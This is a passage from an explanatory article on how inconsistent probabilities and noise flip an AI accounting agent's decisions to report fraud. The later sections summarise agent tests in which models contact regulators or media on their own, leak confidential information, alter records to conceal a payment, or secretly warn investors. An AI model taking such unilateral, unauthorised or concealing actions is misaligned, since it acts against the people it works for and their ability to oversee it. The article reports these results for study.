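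Smaller batches helped only a little. With five items in a prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those made when each item was judged alone, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty items.

For harm and grading, the five smaller models' results imply correlations of 0.76 to 0.94 between two random batchings. If 5% of companies pass the cutoff, the bell-curve formula implies that 28% to 55% of reports would not recur under another batching. This range is rough because the correlations come from Xie and Alanwar's results at cutoffs that many more items passed.

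The batching experiment used only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it didn't measure the effect in larger models. Xie and Alanwar had earlier seen the effect in one closed system, the typed-decision model Jev 1.13. On two sets of Chinese comments, sending 16 comments per request instead of one changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions, while rerunning the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%. Jev judges each comment separately against the shared text, so its decisions on earlier comments in the batch can't explain the difference.

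For ambiguous cases, Xie and Alanwar recommend putting one item in each prompt, with the common instructions first so that the provider can reuse its stored computation and charge less. This would prevent other companies' data from affecting the accounting agent's estimate. The prompt would still list the company's own invoices in some order, but sorting them by date would at least keep that order the same every month.

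## Probabilities that contradict each other

Sorting the invoices by date fixes their order, but the operator still has to choose whether to ask for the probability of fraud or of no fraud. Suppose the model gives 0.92 for fraud and, in a separate request, 0.15 for no fraud, which implies 0.85 for fraud. The difference between the two fraud estimates, 0.07, is the complement gap. With a cutoff of 0.90, the agent would report the company if it asked the first question but not if it asked the second. The model might give the same two answers on every repeat, in which case a test of repeat noise would not reveal the contradiction.

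### Rules that link one probability to another

Probability theory has many rules about how probabilities must fit together. These are the ones that matter most for the invoice case, where P(A | Z) is the probability of A if Z is true:

| Rule | Formula | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to one | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | "Fraud" and "no fraud" |
| Exclusive options that cover every possibility sum to one | P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 1 | Fraud, careless technicians or a software error, if exactly one explains the unlogged visits |
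| Total probability | P(A) = P(Z) × P(A \| Z) + P(not Z) × P(A \| not Z) | Fraud, considered separately for a reliable and an unreliable delivery log |

As an example of the last rule, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.70 that the log is reliable. It gives a probability of fraud of 0.97 if the log is reliable and 0.60 if it isn't. The overall probability of fraud should then be 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.60, or about 0.86. If the model's direct estimate of fraud is 0.91, the agent reports the company. If a developer splits the question into steps, perhaps to make the reasoning easier to check, the agent gets 0.86 and doesn't report it.

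Contradictory answers change a decision only if the probabilities they imply for the same event fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Answers of 0.99 for fraud and 0.08 for no fraud also have a sum 0.07 away from 1, but they imply fraud probabilities of 0.99 and 0.92, and the agent reports the company in both cases.

### Combining two conflicting answers

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market. If the prices contradict each other, a trader can make a guaranteed profit. The largest such profit measures how badly the probabilities contradict each other. The prices that achieve it don't contradict each other, so they can replace the model's original probabilities.

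Let p be the model's probability for the claim and q its probability for the negation. The trader moves the price of the claim to r and the price of the negation to 1 − r. In the type of market they use, the trader earns

2 ln r − ln(p(1 − q)) if the claim is true, and

2 ln(1 − r) − ln((1 − p)q) if it is false.

The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, and it is largest when they are equal. Solving for r gives

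r = √(p(1 − q)) / (√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For 0.92 and 0.15, the square roots are √0.782 = 0.884 and √0.012 = 0.110, so r is 0.884 / 0.994, or 0.89, and the agent does not report the company. In log-odds, the formula takes the midpoint of 2.44 (for 0.92) and 1.73 (for the 0.85 implied by 0.15).

The ordinary average of 0.92 and 0.85 is 0.885, which leads to the same decision as the formula, but the two methods can lead to different decisions. If the model gives 0.98 for fraud and 0.19 for no fraud, which implies 0.81 for fraud, the ordinary average is 0.895 and the formula gives 0.935. An operator who wants to combine answers therefore has to choose the method before seeing the case.

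The guaranteed profit also depends on where on the scale the gap occurs. Answers of 0.50 and 0.60 miss a sum of one by 0.10, as do answers of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair gives the trader more than five times the profit. Paleka and colleagues fail any pair with a profit of at least 0.01. Answers of 0.92 and 0.15 also fail, with a profit of 0.012, although their gap is only 0.07.

Reconciling answers does not necessarily make them more accurate. The researchers built a forecaster that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. It became more consistent on the rules they had optimized for, but not on other rules, and its forecasts did not improve. Similarly, the agent can use the formula to reconcile 0.92 and 0.15 into 0.89, but the formula gives no reason to think that 0.89 is closer to the truth than either original answer.

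### Why complements can agree while other sums fail

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran one of the early tests, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models. They asked about 24 pairs of events in 2025, for example that a random day in England would be rainy and that it would be cold. They asked for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other, then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. Two of them were

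Z1 = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z3 = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

When people answer such questions, Z1 averages about zero. Z3, which has one more positive term than negative, averages above zero, and sums with two extra positive terms average about twice as far from zero. All four models showed a similar pattern, with smaller errors in the larger models. The researchers also asked every question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their mean was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1.

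Psychologists have a model that produces both patterns, called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a person has an underlying probability θ that obeys all the rules but can't read it off directly. Instead, the person imagines N cases, counts how many contain the event, and combines the count with a prior centred on 0.5. With β as the strength of the prior, the answers have

mean = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

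variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)².

With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.95 for fraud gives an average answer of 0.875, and the matching 0.05 for no fraud gives 0.125. These still sum to one because the prior lowers one answer by exactly as much as it raises the other. The effects don't cancel in Z3, because every term contains an extra β / (N + 2β), or 0.083. Z3 adds two terms and subtracts one, so it averages 0.083 instead of zero. For the same reason, the probabilities of three exclusive options would sum to 1.083.

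This model's average probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to one, so checking only their sum would not reveal that a fraud probability of 0.95 comes out as 0.875, below the cutoff. The sum of two single answers would still differ from one by about 0.055 on average, because of random scatter alone. A measured complement gap therefore means little without a comparison to the gap that repeat noise would cause by itself.

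It is less clear how well the Bayesian Sampler describes language models. A rival account, in which random errors corrupt the imagined cases, predicts the same patterns, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't distinguish the two. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because training on next-word prediction can be seen as a form of Bayesian inference, but they present this link as a conjecture. Answering 0.5 to every question would also get Z1 right and Z3 wrong, so the pattern in the sums shows that something pulls the answers towards the middle but doesn't show that the models draw imaginary samples.

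### A claim and its negation, 480 times

Li and colleagues measured both the complement gap and the repeat noise on 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. Each sentence pair has one of three labels describing whether the first sentence implies the second, and each question is labelled affirmative, negative or inconclusive. For every item, they asked each system in separate requests whether each of the three labels applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers per system.

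| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, stated numbers | Qwen3.8-27B, first-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean complement gap | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.293 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.10 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 66.5% |
| Average sum of the two answers | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 47 | 4 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 10 | 196 |
| Pairs on the same side of 0.5 | 6.7% | 11.9% | 41.7% |

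Here "yes" means a probability above 0.5. Jev's average gap was about five times the 0.013 that a perfectly coherent system with the same repeat noise would have had. For Qwen's first-token probabilities, the average gap was 0.293 and the noise baseline was 0.006.

Both Qwen columns come from the same model and differ only in how the probability was obtained. For the label meaning that the first sentence implies the second, the first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label applies" and 0.42 for "the label does not apply". A developer who asked only the negated question would infer an average of 0.58 for "the label applies" instead of 0.11.

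The stated numbers had large gaps less often than Jev's, but those gaps were larger when they occurred. This is probably because Qwen wrote 0.95 or 0.05 in most of its answers. Two such answers either sum to exactly one or miss it by 0.90.

Jev's average gap of 0.064 overstates the problem at a cutoff of 0.90, because its gaps were smaller when it was more confident. They averaged 0.142 when its probability for the label was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when it was at most 0.10 or at least 0.90. If the density f of companies around the cutoff is 1, as in the earlier examples, a gap of 0.018 means that switching to the negated question changes about 1.8% of decisions. The true share may be somewhat higher, since 0.90 is the least confident end of that group. Qwen's first-token probabilities were much less consistent even at these extremes, with an average gap of 0.272.

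Jev did worse when three probabilities had to add up to one. The probabilities it gave separately for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than one for 159 of the 160 items. The average for a single label was 0.38, where coherence requires one third. If a pull towards 0.5 explained this, as in the Bayesian Sampler, Jev's probabilities for statements that are true two thirds of the time should average 0.62. That is almost exactly what Jev gave when asked about the other two labels by name ("either B or C"), but it gave 0.67 when asked about "not A". A pull towards 0.5 can therefore explain only part of Jev's incoherence.

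When Jev chooses among the three labels in a single question, its probabilities always sum to one, but they differ from its yes/no probabilities for the same labels by 0.091 on average. If the accounting agent asked "fraud, careless technicians or a software error?" instead of "fraud, yes or no?", the probability of fraud could easily fall on the other side of 0.90. Jev's developer advises against using a cutoff tuned on one type of question for the other.

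"Not A" and "either B or C" mean the same thing here, yet Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the complement gap itself. Li and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrases, so they can't tell how much of the gap comes from logic and how much from wording.

### Opposite claims compared with paraphrases

Imel and Qi (2026) included paraphrases in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, a study of simulations where language models play people who revise their opinions after seeing what others think. Each simulated person gets a claim, their own previous probability for it and their neighbours' probabilities. To turn a request into its complement, the researchers replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p, so both versions contained the same information. On 2,304 requests taken from a running simulation, Qwen3-4B's paired answers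 summed to 1.18 on average instead of 1.

A cleaner test used 24 small scenarios with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, so that neither version of the claim needed the word "not". It ran Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on these claims and on paraphrases of each. Switching to the opposite claim caused an inconsistency two to ten times as large as the change from a paraphrase, so the complement gap is more than wording noise, at least in these models.

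When the prompt included a record of what had actually happened, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs summed to exactly one. The mean gap over all the pairs was still 0.17, so the other 73 sums must have been off by about 0.67 on average. A spot check of a few pairs could easily have found no problem.

Averaging repeated answers made little difference. When Llama was given evidence, its gap was 0.200 between single answers at temperature zero and 0.168 between the averages of 80 answers to each version. Telling the models that the two outcomes were complementary improved Gemma's consistency, but it increased Qwen's gap by about 0.1 when Qwen was given no evidence.

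Imel and Qi also fed the answers back into later rounds. Two groups of simulated people started with exactly opposite probabilities for opposite claims, so they should have remained mirror images. With evidence, Qwen's two groups were 0.23 to 0.28 apart over five rounds, and the gap between the two groups grew for both Llama and Gemma. An accounting agent that includes last month's estimate in this month's prompt could likewise carry a wording effect forward.

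All three models are small, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. Each request also gave the model several probabilities to weigh, which most fraud prompts would not. The results are therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap in a leading model.

### Reasoning through a cause that the file doesn't state

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on the rule of total probability. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One is a newspaper that may be careful or careless, and the prompt gives only its track record. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of closure, the probability that the newspaper was careful, the probability of closure if it was careful, and the probability of closure if it was careless. The correct figures satisfy the rule, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

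The models therefore estimated the same probability in two ways, either directly or indirectly using the newspaper's reliability. Potash calls the difference between the two estimates, measured in log-odds, the residual. In the invoice case, the direct estimate was 0.91 and the indirect estimate, using the delivery log, was 0.86, so the residual is about 0.5.

A residual of 0.5 from a single wording could be a lasting contradiction or an accident of that wording. To tell them apart, Potash asked each model about some of the items in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Residuals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 would mean that the two routes really disagree, while residuals of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 would mean that the routes agree on average but the answers are unstable.

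Across many items, the calculation is

noise variance = the average variance of the residual across the three wordings

persistent incoherence² = the average of (mean residual over the three wordings)² − noise variance / 3.

The subtraction corrects for the small number of answers, as in the earlier formula for wording noise. Because the models answered each wording once, the noise variance includes repeat noise as well as wording noise.

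| Model | Average difference between routes, percentage points | Persistent incoherence, log-odds (95% interval) | Noise in the difference, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
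| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

Gemini and GLM are about equally noisy, but the disagreement between Gemini's two routes persists across wordings more than GLM's does. A persistent residual of 0.28 corresponds to the difference between probabilities of 0.90 and 0.87, and one of 0.08 to the difference between 0.90 and 0.89. DeepSeek's low average combines near-perfect agreement on most items with large, persistent contradictions on a few. The persistent figures are based on only 83 comparisons, so their intervals are wide, and the zero for Opus doesn't show that it is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

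The noise column describes the difference between two routes. With a two-way cause, such as a careful or careless newspaper, that difference combines five separate answers, so an operator can't use the column as the noise in a single fraud estimate. If the two routes were independent and equally noisy, Haiku's 0.64 would correspond to 0.45 for the direct answer alone. For a company at 0.80 and a cutoff of 0.90, two runs would disagree 18% of the time with a noise of 0.64, but 7% of the time with 0.45. Potash's data don't show how the noise actually divides between the routes.

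The models passed the simpler checks almost perfectly. Each model's probabilities for a claim and its negation, or for all the possible causes, summed to within 0.02 of one at the median, though some sums may have been further off. The probabilities came from separate conversations. The models also did well on total probability in the synthetic items that stated every number, where the task was mostly arithmetic.

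The contradictions grew when a claim had several parts and the prompt described the reliability of the sources only in words, such as "almost always correct". On those items, the average residual was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini, enough to move a probability of 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.83 respectively. It was 0.23 for Opus and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, enough to move 0.90 to about 0.88. These averages include noise, but of all the items, these most resemble a fraud file, because fraud requires both false bills and intent, and nobody gives the agent a numerical error rate for the technicians' log.

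An operator can't remove the contradictions with a fixed correction, because they varied mainly from item to item. When a residual exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the two routes nearly agreed, although the figures for the two most coherent models rest on only two and four cases. A large residual is therefore a reason to distrust the estimate, but it doesn't show which route is more accurate. The route through the unstated cause was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the model.

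Longer reasoning did not make the probabilities more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used 4,400 to 7,200 and were less coherent. When one wording of a question led a model to reason longer than another wording did, the answer was no more coherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that models without reasoning generally violate Bayes' rule when they update probabilities, and that reasoning and the ability to run code greatly improve the results. Both findings can hold if a model needs some reasoning to do the calculation but gains little from more.

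### Guaranteed losses and irrelevant notes

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence across a set of related claims. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. If a model gives fraud a probability of 0.92 and no fraud 0.15, a bettor could sell half a unit of a bet on each, collect 0.535 and pay out 0.50 whichever is true. The guaranteed profit is 0.035 per unit staked, half the complement gap of 0.07.

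For larger sets, software searches for the most profitable combination of bets. The resulting profit also measures how far the probabilities must move to make the whole set coherent, which is more useful for a cutoff. At least one probability has to change by that amount, and none has to change by more. In the fraud example, lowering both answers by 0.035, to 0.885 and 0.115, would make them coherent.

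Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return on the next trading day would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges, using a separate request for each range. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A typical set of Mistral's answers therefore contained at least one probability that was off by about 20 percentage points relative to the others. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but accuracy varied far less than coherence.

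The researchers then added notes to GPT-OSS-120B's prompts that should not have affected the forecast. One mentioned that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, and another that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the answers less coherent. The two with the worst effect were an expression of optimism about the stock and a remark that the writer knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Irrelevant details could raise the guaranteed profit from about 0.002 to 0.02, which is still small but enough to move an estimate from 0.91 to 0.89. E-mails in a fraud file are full of feelings, guesses and unrelated numbers, which might affect estimates in the same way.

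Adding a relevant news headline about the company also made the answers less coherent, perhaps because the model gave it different weight from one question to the next. Random variation caused little of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when one prompt contained all 14 questions. If the accounting agent likewise requested the probabilities of fraud and no fraud together, they would probably sum to one. But the model can produce that sum just by subtracting the first number from one to get the second. The fraud probability could still differ from the one the model gives for fraud alone, so the operator would have removed the visible contradiction without learning whether the estimate depends on how the question is asked.

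### Which contradictions remain in the strongest models

Large complement gaps appear mostly in weaker models or with first-token probabilities. Imel and Qi tested models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the largest gap that Li and colleagues found shrank by more than half when the same model wrote out its probabilities. In Potash's tests, all seven models gave probabilities that summed to nearly one. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's answers to a claim and its negation summed almost exactly to one. Jev is an exception among current systems, but its gaps are small near 0.90 and largest where it is unsure.

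Reasoning through an unstated cause is harder, even for the best models. GPT-6.1 Sol has a small but detectable persistent incoherence, and the data for Opus 5.5 can't rule out a slightly larger one. The contradictions in DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash are large enough to matter for a company near the cutoff. The effect of irrelevant notes could belong in either group, because it was tested only on GPT-OSS-120B, which is more than a year old.

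With a strong model, the negated question is a weak test of consistency. The accounting agent may get 0.91 for fraud and 0.09 for no fraud, but 0.86 for fraud when it first asks whether the delivery log is reliable. If its instructions let it choose how to break up the problem, it may ask about the log one month but not the next, and report the company only in the second month.

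## Agents that must act or hold back

An operator can also give the agent an e-mail tool and general instructions, and let it decide whether to write to the regulator. Such an agent never has to state a probability. Since 2025, researchers have tested agents like this, mostly to find out whether they report wrongdoing at all. The results also give some idea of how often the same agent would decide differently if given the same case again.

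### Reporting a drug company

One of the best-known tests is SnitchBench, which Theo Browne published in May 2025. The agent is an internal auditing tool at a fictional drug company and has access to a log writer and an e-mail client. It receives documents showing that executives hid deaths in a clinical trial. In one version, the standing instructions tell the agent to "act boldly in service of your values". *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) gives the results for that version. The last column of the table shows 2p(1 − p) calculated from those results.

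| Model | Runs that contacted the government | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2 Flash, Grok 3 mini | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Just under 75% | About 38% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 45% | About 50% |
| o4-mini | Just over 25% | About 38% |

On a single fixed scenario like this one, if a model reported in 40% of runs, two runs would disagree 48% of the time. Claude Opus 4 contacted the government in every run but the media in only 80%, so two of its runs would still disagree about contacting the media 32% of the time. Willison doesn't say how many runs each rate is based on, so some of the zeros may be due to small samples.

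Willison then ran a similar test once with o4-mini, which wrote only to the company's compliance and legal departments. In Browne's runs, o4-mini contacted the government about a quarter of the time, so a single run is not enough to show that the model keeps its concerns inside the company. The tests differ slightly, because Willison gave the model all four documents at once and Browne gave them one at a time.

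Willison attributes the reporting to the prompt's call for boldness, combined with clear evidence of a crime and a tool for sending e-mail. The accounting agent also has an e-mail tool, but its evidence is less clear, and its instructions give a number instead of appealing to conscience.

### Three hundred scenarios

Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, dropped the instruction to act boldly. They asked agents to summarise a user's documents and told them only to carry out tasks according to their values. The documents came from 303 fictional scenarios set in companies, education and the police, ranging from concealed product dangers to an employee looking for another job. Each agent could send e-mail, and its contacts included managers, regulators and journalists.

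Four of the ten models never reported anything: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3. Four others reported in a small percentage of scenarios. GLM 5.1 reported in more than 35% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%.

These rates are less informative about flips than SnitchBench's because they cover many different scenarios. A model with a rate of 35% might report the same 35% of scenarios every time, which would give a flip rate of zero. It might also report each scenario in 35% of runs, and then two runs of the same scenario would disagree 46% of the time. Any flip rate in between is possible.

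The results show that at least some decisions flipped between runs. In one category with a single scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to outsiders 33% of the time. That rate requires at least three runs, and if there were exactly three, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagreed.

Reports can also differ in whom they accuse. In some scenarios about employees' private lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the organisation for monitoring its staff instead of reporting the employee. If a model reports the employee in one run and the employer in the next, both count as the same decision in a reporting rate.

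Jeong and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt to encourage reporting, which raised the rate above 75% for almost all models. This shows that the models follow such instructions, but it doesn't measure wording noise, because the rewrite changed the meaning of the instructions.

### Twenty runs of the same scenario

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each of several scenarios 20 times per model. In one, the agent works for an AI company that publishes a misleading safety result and ignores internal complaints. The researchers counted runs in which the agent itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. In another, a founder who is closing his company has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide the payment from investors. The researchers counted runs in which the agent altered company records to conceal evidence.

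With 20 runs, we can count how many of the 190 possible pairs disagree.

| Scenario | Model | Runs with the action | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the safety result | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 20 | 27% |
| Disclosing the safety result | Six models, each | 1 of 20 | 10% |
| Disclosing the safety result | Six other models, each | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Altering the founder's records | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 20 | 51% |
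| Altering the founder's records | GPT-5.5 | 13 of 20 | 48% |
| Altering the founder's records | DeepSeek V4 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

A model with no disclosures in 20 runs could still have a true disclosure rate of up to about 16% (the upper end of the 95% interval), and at that rate 27% of pairs of runs would disagree.

GPT-5.5 also acted differently across runs of the fraud scenario. In one run, it sent the founder's misleading notice to 11 investors and later removed the payment from the records. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence and warned the investors without telling the founder. Lynch and colleagues don't give a rate for such warnings, so we can't calculate how often the decision to warn would flip.

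The researchers ran these tests with Petri, a tool in which a second model, the auditor, plays the people the agent deals with and simulates the agent's tools. The auditor improvises, so the agent may read different messages in each run. The disagreement between runs therefore combines the noise that identical requests would produce with differences in what the auditor wrote.

The researchers searched for scenarios that would provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't show how often agents would act this way in ordinary use. The rates also depended on the details of each scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 disclosed information in none of its 20 runs of the final disclosure scenario, but it sometimes did so in earlier versions, where a human colleague played a more active part.

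### What changes a decision to report

The first large study with Petri, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), put agents to work in fictional organisations and buried signs of wrongdoing among routine documents. The researchers varied how independently the agent worked, whether the leadership was involved, whether the documents contained dramatic hints, and whether there was any wrongdoing at all.

Agents reported more often when they worked independently and when the leadership was implicated. Dramatic hints, such as a remark that the drug regulator must not find out, measurably affected only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. Some agents tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as pouring clean water into the ocean, if the messages about those acts sounded secretive. Anthropic calls the models "noisy and brittle in their disclosure decisions".

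Independence and the leadership's involvement may be good reasons to decide differently, since an agent can hardly take its concerns to the managers who committed the fraud. The secretive tone is harder to defend as a reason. An accounting agent that responds to tone might report a company because its managers write nervous e-mails.

The scoring adds noise and also uses a fixed cutoff. A judge model rated each transcript from 1 to 10, and only ratings of 9 or 10 counted as whistleblowing. In preliminary tests, a judge's first and second ratings of the same transcripts typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, apparently on a general score for bad behaviour. If the same correlation holds for whistleblowing and the scores follow a bell curve, 18% to 23% of verdicts would change on a second rating with the cutoff at the median. With a cutoff that 5% of transcripts pass, 44% to 56% of those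 counted as whistleblowing would not count the second time.

Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The earlier Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, warned that whistleblowing "has a risk of misfiring" when an agent has incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with prompts that invite bold action. None of these tests gives the agent a numeric cutoff, so they can't show whether a number such as 0.90 would make its decisions more consistent.

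### Submitting a form or stopping

Arora and Liu (2026), in *AutoOnboarder*, tested agents that had to either submit or hold back a form asking an insurer to approve genome sequencing for a patient. In 39 of the 180 test cases, the form was valid and the correct action was to submit it. The other 141 had a defect, such as a sample collected before the patient was born, and the correct action was to stop and explain the problem.

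A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 adapted each final agent using 20 practice cases, and could change that agent's prompt, software and underlying model. The researchers ran this process three times with the same practice cases and cost target. The three resulting agents submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the 39 valid forms, so the second and third made opposite decisions on at least 35 of them.

This variation comes mostly from building the agent. Arora and Liu also tested two finished agents three times each, which better measures how much results vary when the same agent is tested again.

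| What they repeated | Cases that changed between success and failure, out of 180 | Flip rate between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one finished agent | 19 | 7% |
| Testing another finished agent | 24 | 9% |
| Building the agent, then testing it once | 63 | 23% |

The finished agents' overall scores hardly changed, with a standard deviation below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their behaviour changed in 70 and 77 of the 180 cases, far more often than their success did. For example, a form that an agent submits with errors in one run and wrongly holds back in the next counts as a failure both times, but the difference would matter to a patient waiting for the test. On valid forms, every change in behaviour was between submitting and stopping.

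As in the fraud case, the agent reads a file and then either sends something to an outside body or doesn't. But each form has a correct answer, the agent has no probability cutoff, and the user wants valid forms submitted, whereas reporting to a regulator is an exceptional step against the agent's own principal. The differences between the three agents matter to an operator who has a coding agent rebuild the accounting agent, because the new version may be far more or less willing to report even if the build instructions stay the same.

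Arora and Liu also describe an earlier test from their laboratory, in which leading models recognised 91% of errors when asked directly whether a patient record contained one. When they filled in the forms through a web browser, the models submitted them anyway and almost never acted on the errors. In the new study, by contrast, an unmodified agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash failed to submit 38 of the 39 valid forms. Arora and Liu suspect the provider changed the model but didn't test this. In both cases, the answer to a direct question would have been a poor guide to what the agent did, so a test of the accounting agent has to record its actions as well as its estimates.

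### Refusing a harmful request

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied refusals across many more cases, sending 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help.

The table gives the share of requests that received more than one label.

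| Model | All 20 settings | Five seeds at temperature 0 | Five seeds at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Two single answers disagree less often than a set of five does. When five answers include more than one label, between 40% and 80% of the possible pairs disagree, depending on how the labels divide. Llama's five answers included more than one label in 23.6% of cases at temperature 1, which corresponds to a flip rate of 9% to 19% between two single answers.

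With only two labels, the average share over all 20 settings falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counts as help, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. A decision to report is closer to this two-label scoring, because the agent either sends the notice or doesn't.

The changes were concentrated in borderline requests. In a closer look at Llama, 89% of the requests about copyrighted text had fewer than 16 of 20 answers with the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough. Still, the pattern resembles that of companies near a cutoff, where a small share of cases produces most of the flips.

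Some of the changes came from the judge. It gave different labels to the two answers in 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama answers. For Qwen 2.5, the figure was 3.61%. Noise of that size could hide a true flip rate of 2% or 3%. A test of reporting can avoid this problem by having software check whether the agent sent the e-mail.

Refusing and reporting are both choices about whether to act, and both can depend on which words the model happens to write first. But developers train models to refuse as the cautious option, while reporting is a drastic action that few would want an agent to take lightly. Larsen's models were also small, and the requests were short and openly harmful. The accounting agent has to work out from a large file whether anything is wrong, so the refusal rates don't directly apply to it.

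### A thousand companies at a cutoff of 0.90

No test directly measures the flip rate of the accounting agent's reports, so we estimate it. Suppose the agent screens 1,000 companies and software compares each estimate with the 0.90 cutoff. Assume five companies have mean estimates in each percentage point around the cutoff and σ is 0.04. Two estimates for the same company then differ by 4.5 percentage points on average. Multiplying 4.5 by five gives about 23 companies whose decisions differ between two runs, a flip rate of 2.3%.

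The next table shows how many decisions change among the 1,000 companies for different amounts of noise and different numbers of companies near the cutoff. All the inputs are assumptions.

| σ | 1 company per percentage point | 5 companies per percentage point | 10 companies per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.04 | 5 | 23 | 45 |
| 0.06 | 7 | 34 | 68 |

Measurements give some support for these values of σ. The typed-decision model Jev had a σ of about 0.01 when it received the same request twice, and the forecasting agent that searched the web and wrote out its reasoning had a σ of about 0.04. If each run also uses a different wording, adding independent wording noise of 0.04 raises the agent's σ to roughly 0.06. Changing the answer format produced a larger average standard deviation, 0.087, but the formula becomes unreliable at that size because the cutoff is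 only 0.10 below the maximum.

The number of companies per percentage point has no such support. It depends on the companies, the files and the model, and nobody seems to have published a distribution of fraud estimates for a realistic set of accounts. The table also doesn't apply to a model that writes only a few distinct values.

With five companies in each percentage point up to 1.00, about 50 have means above the cutoff. As in the earlier example where 5% of companies pass, 11 or 12 of the roughly 50 reports from one run would not appear in the next.

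Monthly reviews make the problem worse, because an agent can't withdraw a report. Suppose the files don't change and each month's run is independent. The highest of 12 estimates is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, or 6.5 percentage points when σ is 0.04. After a year, the agent would have reported about 33 companies whose mean estimates are below the cutoff, in addition to the 50 above it. If each company's error were the same every month, as it might be with a fixed prompt, the agent would report far fewer companies below the cutoff.

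### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here measures how often a decision to report flips at a numeric cutoff, and there may be no published study that does. The tests with e-mail tools have no cutoff, while the studies of probabilities don't let the model send a report. A suitable experiment would combine the two:

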